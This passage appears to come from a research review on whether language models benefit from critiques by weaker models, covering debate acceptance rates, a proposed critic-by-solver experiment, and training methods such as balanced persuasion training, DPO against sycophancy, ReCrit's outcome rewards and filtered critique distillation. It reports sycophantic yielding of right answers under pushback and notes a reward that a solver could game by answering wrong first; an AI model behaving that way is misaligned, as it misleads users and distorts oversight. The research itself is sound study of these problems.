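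Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B also swapped roles on GSM8K, where Qwen scored 91.9% alone and Llama 87.1%. When only Qwen had been right, Llama switched to the right answer 78.5% of the time. When only Llama had been right, it gave up its answer 84.2% of the time. Llama seems to have followed Qwen almost regardless of which was correct, but it still gained 3.6 points because Qwen was usually the one that was right. As the table shows, Qwen was less receptive to Llama and much more selective. This is only one pair of models, and the questions that each alone got right may differ in difficulty, but the result fits the hope that a stronger solver can tell good input from bad.

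Reception may overstate how often a solver would act on a valid critique, because the peers in these debates showed full answers, which the solver could copy. It may also understate how often, because the other copy of the solver usually gave the same answer as the solver, so the peer was outnumbered.

Peer advantage is also an imperfect measure of critique quality, since several of the best critics in the tests by Cupiał and colleagues had much lower first-try accuracy than their solvers. The near-zero gains from weaker peers are therefore a reason to be cautious about weak critics, but not enough to predict that a given weak critic won't help.

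### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The solver seems to matter more in the WritingBench comparisons and the peer in the debates because of what varied in each. On WritingBench, larger critics wrote critiques that were barely better, so using them could not have made much difference. In the debates, peers ranged from clearly worse than the solver to far better, so the choice of peer was certain to affect the results. Solvers' receptiveness also varied widely, but it could not produce a gain when the peer had little useful to contribute.

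Neither study shows which factor matters more when a weak critic critiques a strong solver. Kim and colleagues measured critique quality but combined the solver's willingness with its writing ability. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues measured how often solvers adopted right and wrong answers, but without any critiques. The acceptance formula suggests that with a weak critic, the main limits will be low v and high m, since the solver will have few valid critiques to accept and many mistaken ones to reject. Whether the exchange helps then depends on how selectively the solver accepts critiques, and greater receptiveness alone may do harm.

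### An experiment that would separate the factors

To measure the solver's receptiveness and the critique's quality separately, researchers could pair several critics with several solvers and give every pair the same answers and critiques. Four of each would be enough for a first attempt. At least two of the solvers should be more accurate than every critic when each model works alone.

1. **Fix the answers.** Collect 400 answers, half right and half wrong, to questions with many possible answers. Show each one to every solver as its own earlier answer.
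2. **Collect and grade the critiques.** Have each critic comment on all 400 answers without seeing the answer key. People with the key then mark each critique as valid, mistaken or no objection. This gives v and m for each critic before any solver is involved.
3. **Let every solver revise.** Each solver revises each answer after each critic's real critique, after a shuffled critique from the same critic, and with no critique.
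4. **Measure ability separately.** Give the solvers the valid critiques again and instruct them to carry out the correction whether or not they agree. Their success rate estimates e.

The third step takes 14,400 revisions, which is a modest number for short problems.

A shuffled critique from an unrelated problem is easy to recognise as irrelevant, so it is a weak test of whether the solver reads closely. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) improves on this with misplaced feedback about a different misconception from the same area of mathematics. It compares that with feedback on the real misconception and with a bare statement that the answer is wrong. If all three change the answer equally often, the model is probably solving the problem again rather than using the feedback.

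Comparing valid critiques of wrong answers with mistaken critiques of right answers is not enough to show that a critique's quality matters, because any challenge may prompt a solver to find its own errors. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones when a user mildly disputed them. It did so largely by redoing the calculations. Under several kinds of polite disagreement, the share of replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer.

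To isolate the effect of a critique's quality, researchers can compare valid and mistaken critiques of the same wrong answers. The solver's chance of finding the error unaided is then the same for both, so any difference in outcome must come from the critiques. Weak critics will misidentify the fault often enough to supply plenty of mistaken critiques. Strong critics may supply too few, in which case researchers could ask them for plausible but false objections and analyse those separately.

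The grid of critics and solvers would also show whether the factors multiply. Suppose that, after subtracting changes made without a critique, critic 1 produces a recovery rate of 30% with solver A and 20% with solver B, and critic 2 produces 45% with solver A. If each critic has a fixed v and each solver a fixed a and e, solver B should recover two-thirds as many answers as solver A with either critic, so critic 2 should produce 30% with solver B. A rate well below 30% would mean that the particular pairing matters, perhaps because solver B can't carry out critic 2's critiques or has reason to distrust them.

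The solvers would be defending answers they did not write and might give up too easily, so the experiment should also include a smaller set of each solver's own answers. These answers would not all match, so the critiques would differ between solvers. This set could therefore test only whether solvers accept critiques of their own answers at rates similar to those in the main experiment.

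## Can solvers be made to accept valid criticism and reject mistaken criticism?

Training can make solvers more selective, but it usually has to reward both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Training for only one of these tends to make a solver reject or accept criticism more often, whether or not the criticism is valid. Most of the experiments gave solvers pushback without reasons, reference notes or rival answers, so it is less clear whether a solver can learn to separate a weak critic's good objections from its bad ones.

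### Why one-sided training moves both rates

If every training example contains a right answer, a mistaken objection and a reply that keeps the answer, a solver could learn to check objections, but it would score just as well by ignoring them. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under its own method, two models that respond identically to misleading guidance have the same training loss, however differently they treat good guidance.

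Their experiments gave a model a step-by-step plan before it started work, which is only analogous to giving it criticism. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-4B solved 67% without a plan, 80% with a good plan and 47% with a misleading one. After supervised training on misleading plans alone, it solved 73% without a plan, 70% with a good plan and 67% with a misleading one, so misleading plans did much less harm but good plans no longer helped.

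A further round of reinforcement learning, again with misleading plans only, rewarded the model for reaching the right answer by any route. The score with good plans rose back to 80%, but the score with bad plans fell to 57%. Each change is a difference of three problems. On an online shopping test with Qwen3.5-9B, the benefit of good plans had fallen from 10.4 points to 2.8 after the supervised training, and reinforcement learning did not restore that benefit.

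Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared both kinds of one-sided training with a mixture of the two. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B debate trivia questions and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to later in the debate. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The table shows how often models kept a right answer when the other side argued for a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when the other side argued for the right one.

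| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: kept right / corrected wrong | Llama 3.1 70B: kept right / corrected wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
| Only to resist | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
| Equal mixture | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

The 8B model trained only to resist kept twice as many right answers but corrected only a third as many wrong ones. The 70B model did not become better at resisting, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Training on the mixture made both models more selective, and the 70B model learned this from debates between much smaller models.

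Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired the 70B model with the weaker 8B model on trivia questions. Before training, the pair scored 8.7 points lower when the 70B model went first, which also made it the first to read its partner's argument. After balanced training, the pair scored 2.1 points below the 70B model alone when using that order. The training largely stopped the weaker model from lowering the stronger one's score, but the stronger model still gained nothing from its partner.

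The trained 70B model did gain on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions. When it answered first, its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.6%, while the untrained model's rose from 73.2% to 74.2%. There was no control in which the model simply answered twice, so some of the gain may come from answering again.

The trained 8B model seems to have decided by comparing two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of its decisions to switch using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the rival answer. That strategy is useful in a debate, but a critique that only points out a fault offers no rival answer to compare.

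Training can also unintentionally change how receptive a model is to criticism. The chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues tested became more likely to abandon right answers after its final training stage, preference optimisation, a common way to train models on better and worse replies.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B changed their answers in two situations. When a model's first answer was right, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The yielding rate is the share of these right answers that the model gave up. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer. The updating rate is the share of these wrong answers that the model corrected.

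Before any training, the two Llama models and Gemma abandoned 50% to 74% of their right answers when criticized, averaged over four tests, while Qwen3 abandoned 17%. All four models changed 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when criticized. They changed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points, when the user presented the same criticism as their own opinion.

Ma and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. Each cell below gives the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1's yielding rate, then in its updating rate. A good result is a lower yielding rate and a higher updating rate.

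| Training | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | PopQA (facts) | EX-FEVER (true or false claims) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To resist pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 | −41.9 / +9.6 | −32.9 / −53.7 | −25.9 / −18.3 |
| To use evidence | +20.7 / +7.8 | −26.4 / +11.5 | +4.2 / −12.5 | +11.7 / +15.0 |
| Both | −20.8 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

The worst loss was on EX-FEVER, where training Llama to resist pressure cut the rate at which it corrected itself from evidence by more than half, from around 80%. This loss isn't inevitable, since on PopQA the same training improved both that rate and the rate at which it resisted pressure.

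Training to resist lowered the yielding rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test. The other four were all Qwen3, whose yielding rate rose on every test, perhaps because it had rarely yielded to begin with. In nine of the 12, the training also lowered the updating rate for the note, for the version presented as the user's opinion, or for both, though some of these drops were only about a point.

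Training on both goals together was the most successful remedy. In nine of the 16 combinations, it reduced yielding without lowering either updating rate. Ma and colleagues emphasise that the trade-off persisted in the other seven, but the nine successes show that it can often be avoided. Training solvers to imitate the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, produced a similar mix of successes and trade-offs.

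To find out why yielding and updating are hard to separate, Ma and colleagues compared the models' activations after each kind of message with their activations when there was no second message. Of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding, 38% to 90% were also among the 50 most involved in updating, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The average shifts in activations caused by the two kinds of message were also similar in direction, with a cosine between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

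Some of this overlap may be the effect of any second message on the model, because both measurements used a baseline with no second message. A neutral request to review the answer would have been a better baseline.

Ma and colleagues then tried to separate the behaviours without retraining, using steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations as it answers. They first removed from each of the two directions the part that lies along the other. With this change, 10 of 36 settings on TruthfulQA improved both updating rates without more yielding, up from 5. The gains were tiny, however. In the best setting for Llama 3.1, the model gave up about five fewer right answers, and it corrected about three more wrong answers from the note and one more from the user's version. Picking the best of many settings would produce some improvements of this size by luck.

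The experiment also omits the hardest case a weak critic presents, which is a mistaken objection backed by reasons. The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model could score perfectly by believing every note and ignoring disagreement that came without one.

### Rewarding the change in the answer

An ordinary reinforcement-learning reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a solver earns the same reward for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns a different reward to each of the four possible outcomes: keeping a right answer, abandoning a right answer, correcting a wrong answer, and failing to correct a wrong answer.

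| First answer → answer after feedback | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 |
| Right → right | +0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 |

The reward is 1.6 higher for keeping a right first answer than for losing it, and 1.1 higher for correcting a wrong one than for leaving it. A solver choosing between its first answer and one alternative, exactly one of which is right, should therefore switch only if the first answer is more than 59% likely to be wrong, since 1.6/(1.6 + 1.1) is 59%. Under an ordinary reward the threshold would be 50%.

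Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 produced more corrections, but at 0.4 the solver corrected fewer answers and changed more correct answers to wrong ones. Xu and colleagues apply the reward mainly to the second answer because a solver could otherwise get more reward by starting with a wrong answer and then correcting it. First-answer accuracy changed little.

During training, the solver received feedback that randomly opposed the first answer, supported it, or was a neutral request to verify it. With only opposing feedback, the solver could have learned to change its answer whenever it was criticized, and with only supportive feedback, it could have learned never to change. Because the three were mixed, the solver could not rely on tone and had to recheck its reasoning.

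Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on 200 questions from ChemBench, a chemistry test. When the model was trained with ReCrit, its accuracy rose from 50.5% before feedback to 61% after it. With an ordinary final-answer reward instead, accuracy fell from 56% to 54.5%. That fall is only three questions, but the gain of 21 questions is harder to attribute to chance.

Xu and colleagues report corrected and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Each cell below gives the recovery rate, then the corruption rate, calculated from those shares.

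| Solver | Test | Before training | After ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | ChemBench (chemistry) | 2% / 3% | 33% / 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | TRQA (biology) | 0% / 5% | 24% / 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | EarthSE (earth science) | 0% / 4% | 37% / 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ChemBench | 7% / 4% | 32% / 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TRQA | 3% / 7% | 21% / 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | EarthSE | 6% / 7% | 25% / 9% |

The untrained solvers hardly ever changed their answers, so ReCrit mostly made them revise more often. In every row, solvers corrected more of their wrong answers and abandoned more of their right ones, although the correction rate usually rose much more. On TRQA, the 4B solver abandoned a larger share of its right answers than it corrected of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose 11 points during the exchange because three-quarters of its first answers were wrong. A solver with the 4B solver's ChemBench rates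 would lose accuracy in the exchange if it started above about 74%.

Not all of these changes came from the new reward. ReCrit also uses a separately trained model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks the final option. This effectively gives ReCrit another attempt at the question, which the competing methods don't seem to have had. Xu and colleagues added the components to the 9B solver one at a time, which shows what the reward achieved without that model. The figures are averages over the three tests.

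| Qwen3.5-9B | Recovery rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5% | 6% |
| Ordinary final-answer reward | 7% | 8% |
| ReCrit's rewards, without the extra model | 15% | 4% |
| Complete system | 25% | 10% |

The third row is some of the best evidence that training can raise selectivity. The solver corrected three times as many of its wrong answers and spoiled fewer of its right ones. The ordinary reward, by comparison, raised both rates slightly. Adding the extra model then led the solver to correct more wrong answers but also to spoil more right ones.

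But ReCrit provides almost no evidence about learning from a real critic. Its feedback came from templates that contained no knowledge of the task. In one example, the solver corrected a chemistry answer after a user only asked it to verify its reasoning. The messages were also equally likely to oppose right and wrong answers, so their verdicts carried no information about correctness. A real critic's verdicts may carry some, which a solver trained this way might ignore. Testing the trained solvers on real critiques, both valid and mistaken, would show whether they remain selective.

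### Learning only from weak critiques that worked

Another approach uses real weak critiques but removes bad ones before they can affect the solver. Jin and colleagues did this in the training half of their work on weak critics. The solver answers each question eight times, the weak critic comments on each answer, and the solver revises. A critique enters the training data only if it passes two checks:

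1. **Outcome.** The revised answer is correct.
2. **Rubric.** The critique is relevant to the answer and useful as guidance for revising it.

The rubric is needed because a vague or irrelevant critique can precede a correct answer. The outcome check would even pass a useless comment on an answer that was already right.

The solver then learns to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. A frozen copy of the solver sees the critique, while the copy in training does not. Both go through the original answer token by token, and at each position the training makes their predictions for the next token more alike. If x is the task, c the critique and a the original answer, the loss to minimise for one answer is

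Σₜ KL( S(· | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ‖ S_frozen(· | x, c, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ),

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the addition example, the copy that has read the critique would favour a 4 where the original answer had a 5. The other copy learns to favour the 4 as well, without being told about the carry. After each round, the updated solver writes new answers, and the critic comments on those.

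On IFEval, the stronger model was Phi-4 and the weaker was Phi-4-mini. On GPQA, they were the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The Phi critic first received some training on instruction-following examples. In the table, "average" is mean accuracy over eight tries, and "any of eight" is pass@8.

| Test and measure | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
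| IFEval, average | 61.60% | 68.74% | 68.69% |
| IFEval, any of eight | 75.97% | 80.41% | 78.19% |
| GPQA, average | 38.22% | 42.67% | 39.26% |
| GPQA, any of eight | 70.25% | 76.86% | 76.86% |

The 7-point improvement on IFEval was nearly intact at the end of training. On GPQA, most of the gain in average accuracy had disappeared by then, and the test had only 121 questions. Jin and colleagues report the best scores, which came from different points in training for the two measures. Those scores are probably somewhat too high, because they came from the same questions the researchers used to track progress.

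They also give no results for another training method on the same questions. The solver might have improved as much by learning from its own successful revisions, without a critic. That seems most likely on IFEval, since Phi-4 had improved there even with critiques chosen because they had preceded a failure.

The outcome check needs known answers, which makes it awkward for scalable oversight. A supervisor who can tell which revised answers are right can reward the solver for them directly, and has less need of the weak critic. If nobody can check the answers, only the rubric remains, and someone must judge whether a critique is useful without knowing whether it led to a correct answer. One workaround would be to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the benefit extends to tasks without them, but Jin and colleagues tested only on the kinds of task they had trained on.

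The method also doesn't teach the solver to judge criticism. The filter rejects critiques, and the trained solver answers without them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow them indiscriminately. An advantage of never showing the solver critiques is that it can't pick up this habit as directly.

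### Changing what reaches the solver

It may be easier to control which critiques the solver receives than to change the solver itself. The credulous solver from the earlier example starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and accepts 60% of valid critiques and 30% of mistaken ones. The table compares sending it every critique with two hypothetical alternatives.

| Arrangement | Valid critiques received | Mistaken critiques received | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
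|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every critique | 10 | 16 | 6 | 4.8 | +1.2 points |
| A screen blocks half the mistaken critiques and a fifth of the valid ones | 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | +2.4 points |
| The solver asks about 30 answers, 12 of them wrong | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | +2.5 points |

Screening helps when it prevents more losses than it sacrifices gains. If it blocks a share s_m of mistaken critiques and s_v of valid ones, the condition is

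s_m/s_v > (answers repaired without screening)/(answers spoiled without screening).

Here the right-hand side is 6/4.8, or 1.25, so even a crude screen would help. When the unscreened exchange already does far more good than harm, a screen has to be much better, because there are few losses to prevent.

The harder problem is finding something to screen the critiques. The best critiques helped Phi-4 on GPQA, but choosing them required an answer key. Opera's audits didn't need one, but they relied on a critic stronger than the solver. If the solver screens critiques itself, it relies on the same judgement that made it too ready to accept them.

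A solver that chooses when to request criticism, as in Caddie, must be able to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. If it can, most of its right answers would be protected from mistaken criticism. But a solver that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to request criticism, and in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, feedback was also least likely to correct confident errors.
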